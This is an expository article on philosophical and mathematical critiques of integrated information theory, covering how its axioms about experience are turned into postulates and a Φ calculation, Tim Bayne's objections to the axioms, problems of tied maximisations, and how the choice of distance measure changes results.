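# Philosophical and mathematical critiques of the axioms of integrated information theory

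## How integrated information theory argues from experience to a formula

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. Consciousness here means experience of any kind, including seeing a blue sky or dreaming, and is absent in dreamless sleep. IIT offers a way to work out, for any physical system, whether it has experience, how much, and of what kind. The amount is expressed as a number, Φ (phi). Much of the philosophical and mathematical criticism concerns how IIT gets to that number from a few statements about experience, which Tononi calls axioms.

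In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), which introduced version 3.0 of the theory, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi ask why consciousness depends on the cortex and not on the cerebellum, which has more neurons, and why it fades early in sleep although the brain stays active. They also want a theory that covers newborns, bats, unresponsive patients and machines, none of which can establish whether they are conscious by reporting what they feel.

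Neuroscientists usually begin with the brain and look for the activity that accompanies reports of experience. Oizumi and colleagues doubt that such correlations could ever explain what consciousness is. Tononi (2015), in *Integrated information theory*, sums up the difficulty as "from matter, never mind" and gives a Cartesian reason for starting from experience instead: I am certain of my own experience, whereas the physical world is a very good conjecture that I make from within it. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms & Postulates*, a page of the theory's official wiki, add the practical reason that without a description of experience, nobody knows which properties to look for in the brain's roughly 80 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The Cartesian reason works only if the axioms are certain, but the practical one would hold even if they were merely plausible.

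The argument then runs in four steps:

1. Introspection yields the axioms, which IIT holds to be beyond doubt and true of every conceivable experience.
2. Each axiom gets a matching postulate, a physical requirement on the substrate, meaning the set of physical units that has the experience.
3. The postulates become a calculation, which picks out the substrate and ends in Φ.
4. The experience, according to IIT, is identical to the cause–effect structure that the calculation lays out: everything the substrate's parts do to one another, singly and in combination.

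### Axioms and postulates

Oizumi and colleagues use "axiom" in its old sense of a self-evident truth, and "postulate" to mean an unproven assumption, in this case about the physical world. Tononi set six conditions on the axioms. They must be about experience itself, need no proof, be true of all his experiences, include every essential property of experience, be consistent with one another, and not be derivable from one another.

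The postulates depend on the term "cause–effect power". In IIT, to exist physically is both to affect something and to be affected by something. Plato's *Sophist* contains a similar test, but it requires only one of the two.

The table condenses Tononi's 2015 wording of the five axioms of IIT 3.0. The 2014 paper lists the same axioms but calls the first "existence".

| Axiom | Claim about experience | Postulate about the physical system |
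| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic existence | Each experience exists, and exists from its own perspective, whatever outside observers do. | The system must have cause–effect power upon itself. |
| Composition | Each experience has structure: a book, a blue colour, a blue book on the left. | Subsets of the system's elements must also have cause–effect power within it. |
| Information | Each experience is the particular way it is, and so differs from other possible experiences. | The system must have a specific cause–effect structure, which differs from other possible ones. |
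| Integration | Each experience is a whole. Seeing the word "BECAUSE" is not seeing "BE" plus seeing "CAUSE". | The structure must not reduce to the structures of independent parts. |
| Exclusion | Each experience has definite content, neither less nor more, and flows at a definite speed. | Only one set of elements counts, at one grain of space and time: the one whose structure is maximally irreducible. |

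The step from the second column to the third is an abduction, not a deduction. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, call it "inference to a good explanation". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* illustrates this with the first row. Epiphenomenalists believe that conscious states have causes but no effects, so someone can accept that experience exists and deny that it has cause–effect power. The inference rests on three assumptions that none of the axioms contains, so the postulates are uncertain even if the axioms are certain. The assumptions are that a world exists outside experience, that physical existence is cause–effect power, and that one should analyse things down to the smallest units that have such power.

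### What version 4.0 changed

The 2023 version makes existence a "zeroth" axiom, the starting point for the five others. The other half of the old first axiom, intrinsicality, is now its own axiom, which states that experience exists for itself. The five are now ordered intrinsicality, information, integration, exclusion, and composition. Composition moved to the end because the calculation first uses the other four to find the substrate, then examines its internal structure.

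The axioms became shorter, and some of their content changed. The information axiom used to include the claim that each experience differs from other possible ones. It now states only that an experience is "this one", and Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, treat the difference from other experiences as a consequence. The exclusion axiom no longer mentions speed or grain, though the corresponding postulate still requires a definite grain.

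The definition of an axiom has also changed. In 2014 axioms were defined as self-evident truths. Hendren and colleagues write that they are "not necessarily self-evident" but are irrefutable, meaning that trying to doubt one ends up confirming it. Tononi and Boly apply this test to each axiom. They argue, for example, that someone who tries to imagine an experience made of two independent parts, a flash and a bang, will instead imagine a "flashbang", which is one experience. On their account, space, time and the sense of self are not axioms because we can conceive of experiences without them.

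The mathematics changed more than the axioms did between IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0. IIT 3.0 used a single quantity, Φ, both to identify which set of units was conscious and to measure how conscious it was. IIT 4.0 uses φ_s ("system phi") to identify the substrate and Φ to measure the quantity of consciousness. It also uses a new measure of the difference between probability distributions and explicitly counts the relations among a system's causes and effects. The calculation described below is from IIT 4.0.

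### From a system to Φ

The calculation starts from a transition probability matrix. It has a row for every state the system could be in now and a column for every state it could be in one step later, and each cell holds the probability of that transition. To find the probabilities, one sets the system into each possible state, including states it would never reach by itself, and records what happens next. All starting states get equal weight. The system is Markovian, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one. Nothing else about the system enters the calculation, so mass or charge matters only through its effect on these probabilities.

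One then picks a candidate set of units and treats everything outside it as background. The candidate's present state makes some next states, and some possible causes, more probable than they would be by chance. IIT 4.0 scores each possible effect by multiplying its probability given the present state by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to its chance level. It keeps the effect with the highest score and selects the cause in much the same way.

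Now comes the partition, an imagined cut through the system's connections. Cutting a connection means replacing whatever travels along it with random noise. If *p* is the probability of the chosen effect in the intact system and *q* its probability after the cut, the loss is

φ = *p* × log₂(*p* / *q*)

with a matching formula for the cause. The cuts have a direction, so that one can sever a part's inputs and leave its outputs alone. This matters a good deal. If influence runs only one way between two parts, then cutting the non-existent return path costs nothing, and the whole scores zero. A purely feed-forward network is therefore unconscious according to IIT, however elaborate it is, and Oizumi and colleagues accept that such a network could behave exactly like a conscious system.

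A system can be cut in many ways. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) uses the partition with the smallest loss relative to the largest loss that such a partition could cause, and calls it the system's "weakest link". φ_s is the loss across that partition on the cause side or the effect side, whichever is smaller.

Overlapping sets of units can all have a positive φ_s, but only the set with the highest value is a substrate of consciousness, and every set that shares a unit with it is excluded. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units, A, B and C. The φ_s is 0.17 for A and B together, 0.13 for all three, and 0.04 for A alone. The substrate is therefore the pair A and B, and C is only background to the experience, even though all three units together also form an integrated system.

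The exclusion axiom does not by itself imply this rule. It states that an experience has definite borders, but a definite set of units need not be the maximal one. To get the maximum, IIT's developers add a "principle of maximal existence" (what exists is what exists the most). They justify the weakest link with a companion principle of minimal existence (nothing exists more than the least it exists). Neither principle is an axiom; Tononi and Boly list both among the ontological principles they bring in when formulating the postulates.

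Once the substrate has been identified, any subset of its units that has an irreducible cause and effect within it contributes a "distinction", and distinctions whose causes or effects overlap contribute "relations". Each distinction and relation has its own φ value, and Φ is the sum of these values. The number of possible distinctions and relations grows quickly with the number of units, and five binary units already allow up to 31 distinctions and more than two billion relations. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. Researchers working with brain data have computed proxies instead.

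The distinctions and relations together make up the cause–effect structure. IIT's last step is to identify the experience with this structure, not with the neurons or other units underneath it. According to the theory, the structure's shape is how the experience feels, and Φ measures how much experience there is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a more modest theory might treat the postulates as conditions for consciousness without making any claim about what consciousness is.

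### Two units that copy each other

McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, work through about the smallest possible case, in which two binary units, A and B, swap values at every step. If A is 1 and B is 0, then one step later A will certainly be 0 and B will be 1.

If we cut the wire from A to B, B receives noise, and the probability that its next value is 1 falls from 1 to 1/2. The loss is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. (IIT 4.0 calls the unit an "ibit" because of the probability in front of the logarithm.) If B copied A correctly only 90 per cent of the time, the loss would be 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.76.

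That covers one cut in one direction of time, but the full calculation also includes the backward direction and the other partitions. Since A is 1 now, B must have been 1 a step ago, and noise on that wire again causes a loss of 1 bit. Cutting both wires lowers the probability of the predicted joint state from 1 to 1/4, a loss of 2 bits. IIT 4.0 compares partitions by loss per connection cut, which is 1 in every case here, and breaks ties by taking the larger total. So φ_s for the pair is 2, not 1. Neither unit alone is a competing candidate, because neither affects its own next state. Unless the pair belongs to a larger, more integrated system, it is a substrate of consciousness.

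Unfolding the structure gives two distinctions, one for each unit, and each adds 1 to Φ. A's present value fixes both B's previous value and B's next value, and this overlap between A's cause and its effect counts as a relation, which also adds 1. The same holds for B, so Φ = 4. McQueen and colleagues get the same structure for all four states of the pair, so by IIT 4.0 two units swapping values have a minimal experience, which is the same whatever the values are.

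They describe the pair's non-zero consciousness as robust because versions 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 all give that result, but the latest revision reduces it to zero. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) argue that a system which can only do one thing next has no alternatives of its own, and so makes no difference to itself. They cap φ_s with a term equal to −log₂(*p*), where *p* is again the probability of the chosen effect. For a perfect copier *p* is 1, so the term and φ_s are both 0. A system now needs some noise for φ_s to be above zero. A single unit that tends to keep its own value has its highest φ_s, 0.427, when it keeps that value about 74 per cent of the time. Tononi and Boly have adopted the requirement for noise. The verdict on the two units has changed from conscious to not conscious, although the five axioms are the same as in 2023.

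Tim Bayne criticises the axioms, while Bjorn Merker, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf criticise the identification of the mathematical result with consciousness. Kleiner and Tull's *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* formalises the mathematics in between, without criticising any step, and gives a general definition that includes IIT 3.0 as a special case.

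## Are the axioms self-evident, and do they rule anything out?

The most detailed examination of the axioms is *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, by the philosopher Tim Bayne (2018). Bayne holds each axiom to two requirements. It must describe something self-evidently essential to all consciousness, including that of infants, people with brain damage, other animals and any machine that might be conscious. It must also constrain theories of consciousness, giving anyone who accepts it a reason to reject a theory they might otherwise hold. Bayne considers the five axioms of IIT 3.0, most of them in more than one reading, and finds no reading that meets both requirements.

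The first part is strict. Bayne requires consciousness researchers in general, not just one person, to find an axiom self-evident, and a claim arguably fails if reasonable people reflect on it and remain unconvinced. The second part may look unfair. In the comments on the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne, “On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness”*, Niccolo Negro asked why a description of experience needs to be useful as well as true. Hedda Hassel Mørch, a philosopher at the University of Oslo who defends IIT's method, answered that IIT itself presupposes this, because axioms that could not guide the search for a theory could not support one either.

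### Existence and composition

The first axiom of IIT 3.0 combines two claims, one of which is that consciousness is real. Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish dispute this, but Bayne grants it because so little follows from it. Nearly every theory of consciousness assumes that there is something to explain, and the few people who disagree will reject the axiom.

The other claim is that consciousness is intrinsic, meaning that whether and how something is conscious depends on that thing alone. Externalists such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye deny this. They hold that a person's experience depends partly on their history or their relations to the environment, so two people with identical brains could in principle have different experiences. Externalism is controversial but not self-evidently wrong, so the axiom is not self-evidently right.

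The separate intrinsicality axiom of IIT 4.0 is weaker than the claim Bayne attacked. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory Wiki*, explain it as the claim that experience always has a subjective point of view. Their example is a musician so absorbed in a solo that she has no thought of herself but still hears it from a perspective. An externalist can accept this and dispute the postulate instead, which still requires a conscious system to have cause–effect power within itself. The weaker axiom does not resolve the dispute with illusionists. Albantakis and colleagues argue that doubting one's experience is itself an experience, but an illusionist can agree that the doubting happens and deny that it has the felt quality in question.

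Composition is the claim that experience has structure. Ordinary human experience clearly does, but Bayne asks whether the experience of a newborn, a meditator, a simple organism or an artificial agent does too. The question is difficult for IIT because the theory attributes some consciousness to very simple things. Tononi wrote in 2008 that even a binary photodiode, a light sensor with two states, "is not completely unconscious". It is hard to see what the several components of its experience would be. Colin Klein, a philosopher at the Australian National University, adds in the symposium that the photodiode seems to violate the integration axiom too, since something without components has nothing to integrate.

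Hendren and colleagues defend the composition axiom with the taste of grapefruit, which seems simple but is sour, bitter and sweet at once. They concede that introspection no longer helps with an experience of a bare, unspecified "this". Barrett and colleagues interpret IIT as allowing experiences with a single component, but not experiences with none. The revised arithmetic fits that interpretation, because a single unit that tends to keep its own value can have a positive φ_s, and one unit can contribute only one distinction. This interpretation mostly removes the tension with the photodiode, although the 2023 axiom still uses the plurals "distinctions" and "relations". It also means that the axiom excludes only an experience of nothing at all.

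Even before that retreat, Bayne thought the composition axiom did not constrain theories of consciousness, because every theory accepts that experience contains differences. Theories disagree about what kind of differences these are and how they arise. He contrasts the axiom with Ray Jackendoff and Jesse Prinz's intermediate-level theory, which holds that only representations at a middle level of processing become conscious. That is a substantive claim about the structure of experience, but its defenders present it as an empirical one about humans.

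### Information

The information axiom says that each experience is the particular way it is, but Bayne remarks that this is equally true of every toaster and every hamster. He looks for a more substantial reading in Tononi's 2008 comparison between a person and a photodiode, both facing a screen that lights up. The photodiode distinguishes two possibilities, so its response carries log₂(2) = 1 bit. A person who sees the lit screen also distinguishes it from a red screen, a green screen and every frame of every film ever made. (With a million equally likely alternatives, the same formula gives about 20 bits.) Tononi thought this larger range raises the person's level of consciousness.

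Bayne considers three claims that one might draw from the comparison:

- A creature's level of consciousness depends on the range of discriminations it can make. Whether or not this is true, it concerns degrees of consciousness, whereas an axiom should describe what is essential to having any.
- To be capable of one conscious content, a creature must be capable of a range of them. The difficulty is to say which range. People with achromatopsia have lost the ability to experience colour but still experience brightness, motion and shape, so seeing a screen as light cannot require the ability to see it as red. A demand for a wide range also fits badly with a conscious photodiode.
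- The content of a conscious state depends solely on its relations to all the system's other states. This is a version of conceptual role semantics, a minority view among theories of content. It implies that two people cannot share any content unless they share all of them. Bayne suspects that IIT's developers would accept it, but it is far from self-evident.

A later dispute concerns the role of alternative experiences. Oizumi and colleagues (2014) wrote in the axiom that an experience "is what it is by how it differs from alternative experiences". Romain Brette, in his commentary *Does the present moment depend on the moments not lived?* (2022), objects that experiences a person is not having cannot inform the one they are having. Albantakis, in *To be or to know* (2022), replies that critics should not "over-psychologize" the axiom, which means only that an experience is specific and not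 generic, and does not require the subject to have access to any information.

Her "only" fits the newer wording better than the 2014 wording. Hendren and colleagues explain that the contrast with other experiences had to be dropped because it fails IIT's own test for an axiom. It is conceivable, if unlikely, that the experience I am having now is the only possible one. Their explanation comes close to conceding Brette's point. The objection therefore succeeds against IIT 3.0 but does not apply to the axiom of IIT 4.0, which, unlike the earlier version, is also true of objects such as toasters.

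However, the theory still uses alternatives, since Albantakis and colleagues measure a system's information against a uniform distribution over all its possible states. A defender can reply that these alternatives are physical states needed to describe causal power, not experiences that contribute to the present one. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the comparison part of IIT's account of causation, and the axiom no longer gives any reason for it.

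### Integration

Tononi and his colleagues explain integration mostly through examples. Besides split words such as "BECAUSE", they give the example of seeing a red triangle, which is not the same as seeing a triangle plus seeing redness. Bayne thinks these examples point to representational unity, which two experiences have when they belong to a larger experience whose content goes beyond the two contents side by side. The axiom is false if it means that any two experiences a person has at once are unified in this way. People with associative agnosia experience the features and parts of an object but fail to combine them into a whole. Anyone can also hear birdsong while feeling a dull pain in the calves without the two combining into an experience with any further content.

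Bayne then considers a stronger form of unity, gestalt unity, in which neither experience could exist without the other. The pain could not occur without the experience of the birdsong, and two people could not share any experience unless they shared all of them. Yet researchers who study shape perception assume that people in very different moods can see the same shape. His last candidate is phenomenal holism, the view that experiences do not consist of simpler experiences. Bayne has defended a restricted version of this view. But holists and their opponents, the atomists, can agree on what an experience is like and disagree only about whether simpler experiences underlie it, so introspection cannot settle which side is right.

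IIT's developers now seem to mean a looser kind of unity. Hendren and colleagues give the example of someone who stares at a sunset while pondering democracy. The two are almost unrelated, but the person experiences both in one moment, which is enough for integration under IIT. By this standard, the birdsong and the pain are integrated too, and agnosia only changes which parts of a scene cohere, so Bayne's counterexamples do not refute this version.

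The argument for the integration axiom is again that nobody can imagine an exception. Albantakis and colleagues hold that trying to imagine one produces two experiences, each of them unified. This may be true only because of how one counts experiences. If an octopus had two unconnected streams of experience, IIT would count two experiences, and the axiom would hold of each. The axiom would hold equally well of an octopus with one stream, so it cannot help anyone find out how many streams an octopus has. A harder case for the axiom would be partial overlap, in which a subject experiences A together with B, and B together with C, but not A together with C. Imagining two wholly separate experiences does not show that this is impossible.

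### Exclusion

In IIT 3.0, the exclusion axiom was that experience is definite in both its content and the speed at which it flows. Bayne agrees that some contents are definitely present in an experience and others definitely absent, such as whether one's blood pressure is high or low, which is Tononi's example of an absent content. But this leaves room for borderline contents, just as the existence of tall and short people leaves room for people who are neither clearly tall nor clearly short. To constrain anything, the axiom would have to exclude vague contents, and some contents do seem to be vague. Someone who sees a tiger probably does not see it as having any exact number of stripes.

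In their discussion of the information axiom, Hendren and colleagues argue that someone gazing at the Milky Way has a fully specific experience despite being unable to count the specks of light. They are right that an experience should not be inferred to be vague just because the person cannot describe it exactly, but this does not establish that the experience contains a definite number of specks, or of stripes. They also count the hazy whiteness of staring at a blank white wall as a specific experience. If haziness can be specific, so can an indeterminate number of stripes. The tiger is then no longer a counterexample, because the axiom no longer excludes vague contents.

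Bayne's objection to the axiom's claim about speed no longer applies, because the axiom has dropped that claim. Tononi and colleagues had said that an instant of consciousness lasts anywhere from a few tens to a few hundred milliseconds. Bayne replied that a duration that varies this much puts no clear constraint on a theory. He also doubted that people can introspect this duration, since they judge the fine timing of events poorly and have direct access only to the temporal relations among the things they experience.

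The rest of the exclusion axiom concerns the borders of an experience. Barrett and colleagues, who defend IIT against several other criticisms, state it as the claim that when an experience exists, no other experience with more or less of the same content exists at the same time. They write that this, unlike the other axioms, "is not obvious from introspection", though they consider it a reasonable assumption. They seem to be right about introspection. If a second experience containing only the left half of your visual field existed alongside yours, nothing in your own experience would reveal it. In this form exclusion does constrain theories, but a reasonable assumption doesn't meet either the 2014 or the current definition of an axiom.

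### Evident to whom?

Several of Bayne's objections depend on disagreement among experts. In her contribution to the symposium, Mørch argues that much of this disagreement is irrelevant, because the axioms need only be self-evident on introspection and externalists mostly argue from other considerations, such as how to fit consciousness into the rest of science. She admits that some externalists do appeal to introspection, reporting that colours and other qualities seem to belong to the objects around them and not to the experience. People can also misjudge their own experiences. IIT therefore needs a way to tell correct judgements from mistaken ones, and she suggests using experiments. If an axiom leads to a postulate that passes its tests, this counts in favour of the axiom.

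Mørch argues that experiments are not enough on their own, because researchers can test the postulates only where they can already tell who is conscious, chiefly in responsive humans and closely related animals. Extending the results to unresponsive patients, artificial intelligence or distant species requires a principle that observation cannot verify. Support from introspection would make that step better justified than it would be by experiments alone.

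Bayne thinks this asks too much of introspection. People can learn through introspection what their experience is like, but not whether it is an intrinsic property, so externalists can trust introspection and still reject the axiom. People may also be able to work out what their own experience, or even all human experience, must be like, but Bayne struggles to see how they could learn this about every possible experience. His example is the thesis that everything a subject experiences at one time belongs to a single experience. Even if introspection established this for humans, it would give no reason to believe it of cephalopods. "Maybe we are outliers in the cosmos of consciousness", he writes, and he thinks IIT's panpsychist leanings give its proponents particular reason to take that possibility seriously.

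The move to IIT 4.0 weakens this objection less than most others. The current definition requires an axiom to be irrefutably true of every conceivable experience, but humans can only judge this by what they can conceive. This hardly matters for the existence axiom, since each person needs to consider only their own case, but people might fail to imagine exceptions to the other five because human imagination is limited.

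Klein would avoid the problem by changing what the axioms are for. Euclid's postulates once seemed obvious truths about space. Mathematicians then showed that other geometries are consistent, and one of these proved to describe spacetime better. Geometers now use a set of axioms to define a class of systems, called models, and treat whether anything in the world resembles one as a separate question. IIT's axioms could work the same way. Klein does not find IIT attractive, but he thinks its developers have done interesting work on the properties of their models. He thinks the weak point is connecting the models to brain data.

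The axioms then lose the certainty that set them apart. Hendren and colleagues reject the comparison with mathematics, because mathematical axioms are true by stipulation and theirs are supposed to be facts of experience. Bayne worries that other sets of axioms would define other models of consciousness, and that researchers would need some way to choose among them.

Bayne proposes treating consciousness as a natural kind, like gold or hepatitis. Doctors first knew hepatitis by its symptoms. Researchers looked for what made these symptoms occur together, found certain viruses, and could then test who had the disease. They could likewise start from the various signs of consciousness, including its links with attention, working memory and the control of behaviour, see which of them cluster, and look for the mechanism responsible. None of the signs has to be essential, and cases where some appear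 without others are useful data. IIT could be developed in this way too. Bayne credits the theory with a natural explanation of why human experience is typically unified, which many rival theories do not address.

Mørch doubts that this method would reach unfamiliar minds either. Whatever underlies human consciousness will belong to many kinds at once. Some will be functional and others neurological, and only some will be broad enough to include an octopus or a computer. Finding the mechanism in humans does not settle which of these kinds is relevant. Bayne agrees "wholeheartedly" in his reply and calls this one of many tough challenges. He also accepts that consciousness may not be a natural kind at all, but thinks researchers will find out only by trying the approach.

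### What else the axioms fit

Even if all the axioms were certain, most of them would fit many things besides experience. Bayne's remark about toasters concerns only the information axiom, but it applies to most of the axioms. A thunderstorm exists, is a specific storm, has related parts, and extends only so far. The clearest exception is intrinsicality, since a storm presumably does not exist for itself.

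Albantakis partly answers this when she writes that properties true of every experience are bound to be basic. A description of experience can be correct even if it is also true of other things. However, IIT 4.0 requires more than a correct description. Albantakis and colleagues claim that the postulates are sufficient for consciousness as well as necessary, on the grounds that the list of axioms is complete. They reject other candidates, such as affect and will, for the same reason they reject space and time. A complete list in this sense contains every property that all experiences share. It does not follow that only experiences have all these properties, still less that only conscious systems have their physical counterparts.

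Negro doubts that the list is complete even in that sense. He argues that the axioms describe experience as a scene one passively takes in, whereas he also feels able to change the scene. Mørch replies that creatures without this feeling are conceivable, citing the "Weather Watchers" Galen Strawson imagined in 1994. IIT introduces causal power over oneself only with the first postulate.

In *Axioms & Postulates*, Hendren and colleagues respond similarly to the charge of triviality. They concede that an axiom may appear trivial, but say its importance becomes clearer when it is paired with its postulate. This is probably the best reply available for the reworded axioms. It means that IIT's ability to rule anything out comes almost entirely from the postulates, and that the axioms can justify those exclusions only if the step from axiom to postulate is sound.

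## Do the axioms lead to the postulates and to one definite Φ?

Someone who accepts every axiom still needs two steps to get to Φ, and critics have found gaps in both. The first step turns the axioms, which are statements about experience, into postulates, which are requirements on physical systems. The second turns the postulates into a formula for Φ.

### Deduction or abduction?

Bayne thinks the IIT literature up to 2018 most naturally suggests that the postulates are deduced from the axioms, as geometrical theorems are deduced from Euclid's. For example, IIT's developers described the postulates as "derived" from the axioms. The alternative is that the postulates are inferred by abduction. Someone who sees wet streets may infer that it rained last night, but a street-cleaning lorry could also have wetted them, so preferring rain requires further knowledge. Bayne finds this account far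 more plausible than the deductive one, but an inference of this kind would not normally be called a derivation. Anyone who relies on abduction also has to show that their explanation is better than the competing ones, and Bayne found that IIT's developers had not considered any.

Niccolò Negro (2022), in *Axioms and postulates: Finding the right match through logical inference*, argues that deduction and abduction each have a drawback as ways to get from the axioms to the postulates. A deduction needs a bridging premise for every axiom. For integration it might be "if an experience is unitary, the cause–effect power of its substrate is irreducible". Introspection cannot supply this premise, because half of it is about the physical world. Nor can we rely on a general rule that substrates share the properties of experiences, since an experience of red doesn't need a red substrate. An abduction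 doesn't need such premises, but it does need a comparison with the explanations rival theories could give. Global neuronal workspace theory, for instance, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so a defender could try to explain the unity of experience by the broadcast.

IIT's defenders, including the neuroscientist Christof Koch, describe the step from the axioms to the postulates as abduction. Albantakis and colleagues say a good explanation should cover many facts in a unified and precise way, cohere with itself and with what else we know, make testable predictions, and be simpler than the alternatives. The last criterion requires a comparison. Albantakis and colleagues compare realism, the assumption that a world exists outside experience, with solipsism, which they say "explains nothing and predicts nothing", but they make no such comparison when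 they formulate the five postulates. They also ask only for a "good" explanation, which is a lower standard than the best one, since two incompatible explanations can both be good.

Experiments might be able to compare formulas for Φ instead, but so far they have not tested them. The Cogitate Consortium ran a large experiment in which supporters of IIT and of the global workspace theory agreed on predictions in advance. Robert Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, points out that this experiment tested where in the brain IIT locates consciousness and did not test the theory's formal apparatus. A success therefore could not have favoured one formula for Φ over another.

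Chis-Ciure has proposed a third kind of link, a "transcendental deduction". Kant used this term for an argument that we are entitled to apply certain basic concepts to what we experience. In Chis-Ciure's proposal, nine such concepts underlie both the axioms and the postulates, so each postulate applies to the physical world the same concept that its axiom applies to experience. This would explain why each axiom has a matching postulate. But sharing a concept may not be enough to give an axiom and its postulate the same content. A visual scene and an electronic circuit can both be wholes, but we need a further argument to show that the scene's wholeness corresponds to what the circuit loses when noise replaces a signal.

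### Ties

If the axioms fixed the calculation, every system would have exactly one Φ. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, wrote an algorithm that finds every value of Φ permitted by the definition in IIT 3.0. Every published value they examined was an arbitrary choice among equally valid ones. The valid values often included both zero and positive numbers, which leaves open whether the system is conscious. Negro cites this result when discussing the inference.

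The cause is a tie in one of the calculation's many maximisations. In one example, an AND gate, A, and an OR gate, B, each receive the present values of both gates, and both are now off. IIT 3.0 requires finding the past units about which A's present state gives the most irreducible information. Since A is off, A and B cannot both have been on one step earlier. This leaves three of the pair's four possible past states and raises the probability that each gate was off from 1/2 to 2/3. The three candidates (A's past, B's past, and the two together) all score exactly 1/6. The definition requires one of them, and the choice changes the cause–effect structure from which IIT 3.0 calculates Φ. This pair of gates has 83 permissible values of Φ, including zero.

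Oizumi and colleagues suggested choosing the largest set in a tie, which settles this case, but ties also occur between sets of equal size. Other researchers have argued for the smallest set, which here leaves A's past and B's past tied. IIT 4.0 calculates Φ differently, so the figure of 83 applies only to the older version. But a new measure cannot remove this kind of tie by itself, because an AND gate treats its two inputs alike, and any measure that depends only on the gate will score them equally. Some further rule has to break the tie, and it is hard to see how a statement about experience could supply it.

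Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024), in *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, try to make uniqueness part of IIT's foundations. They object that IIT's axioms are informal and depend on one particular mathematical version of the postulates, which makes it unclear whether the axioms are necessary. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the maps between them. Category theory often defines a structure by a "universal mapping property", a condition that requires exactly one map of a certain kind to exist. A simple example is the largest element of an ordered set, which every other element is smaller than or equal to. Phillips and Tsuchiya match each of the five axioms to a construction of this type.

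Phillips and Tsuchiya's categorical formulation gives the axioms a precise common form, but it doesn't yet select a theory. They acknowledge that "there are still many choices of categories". Requiring a unique item also doesn't guarantee that one exists. If two overlapping sets of units tie for the top score, for example, nothing meets the condition.

### Kleiner and Tull's general definition

Kleiner and Tull leave the inference from experience aside and ask what the calculation needs in order to run. Their answer has three ingredients:

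- **A class of systems.** Each system has a set of states, a set of subsystems, and various ways of dividing it. For each division there is a corresponding cut system.
- **Spaces of experiences.** Each element has an intensity, which is zero or a positive number. Any two elements have a distance between them, and one can rescale an element to any intensity.
- **A cause–effect repertoire.** This is a rule that describes how the present state of one subsystem constrains the past or next state of another, and how the description changes when one divides them.

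The rest is an algorithm that uses one operation repeatedly. If *e* describes something intact and *e*(*z*) describes it after a cut *z*, then its integration is

φ(*e*) = min *d*(*e*, *e*(*z*))

where *d* is the distance and the minimum runs over all genuine cuts. The algorithm first applies this to each subset of units, finds the past and future units for which the integration is largest, and rescales the result so that its intensity equals its integration. Kleiner and Tull call the rescaled result a concept. The algorithm then collects all the concepts into one shape, cuts the system as a whole, and measures how far the shape moves. The subsystem with the largest integration is the conscious one. Its rescaled shape is the experience, and the shape's intensity is Φ.

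Any choice of the three ingredients yields what Kleiner and Tull call "an IIT". One choice gives IIT 3.0, and another gives the quantum version by Paolo Zanardi, Michael Tomka and Lorenzo Campos Venuti.

The exercise also exposes defects in the original theory. Kleiner and Tull object that its developers presented it through examples, which hide its essential structure, and that it covers only fairly simple classical systems. Some of its rules are also incomplete. IIT 3.0 calculates the likely past of several units by multiplying the probabilities for each unit, and the product can be zero for every past state. This happens if two units both copy a third and an experimenter sets the two copies to different values, since no past state could have produced that combination. The probabilities then cannot be normalised, so an answer must be stipulated. The definition also refers to "the" subsystem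 with the largest integration. Kleiner and Tull acknowledge in a footnote that this raises a problem of unique existence, and suggest that category theory might help.

Kleiner and Tull describe their approach as axiomatic in the sense that group theory is axiomatic. Their conditions define a class of mathematical objects, and they "neither motivate nor criticize" these conditions as a model of consciousness. Someone could therefore accept every definition in the paper while rejecting all of Tononi's claims about experience, so the paper cannot support those claims. It does make the theory's free choices easier to see. One of them is the distance *d*, which the general definition doesn't require to satisfy the usual mathematical conditions for a distance.

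### Choosing a distance

A unit with two states might keep its present value with probability 0.75. The probabilities for its next state are then (0.75, 0.25), and replacing its input with noise changes them to (0.5, 0.5). How large is this change?

Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory, takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each state and averages over the states. Here that gives 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits. The earth mover's distance, which IIT 3.0 uses, multiplies the amount of probability that must be moved by the distance it moves. Moving 0.25 from one state to the other, a distance of 1, gives 0.25. The "intrinsic difference" of IIT 4.0 keeps only the largest term of the Kullback–Leibler sum, which is 0.75 × log₂(1.5), or about 0.44.

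These three measures can rank cases differently, so choosing between them matters more than choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose eight wires together transmit one of 256 symbols, and one wire is perfectly reliable while the other seven carry only noise.

| Measure | Unit that keeps its value 75% of the time | Eight wires, one reliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.19 | 1 |
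| Earth mover's distance | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Intrinsic difference | 0.44 | 0.008 |

The first two measures give the wires a higher score, whereas the intrinsic difference gives the single unit a score about 56 times that of the wires. IIT selects the weakest partition and then the set of units with the highest score, so changing the ranking can change which units count as conscious.

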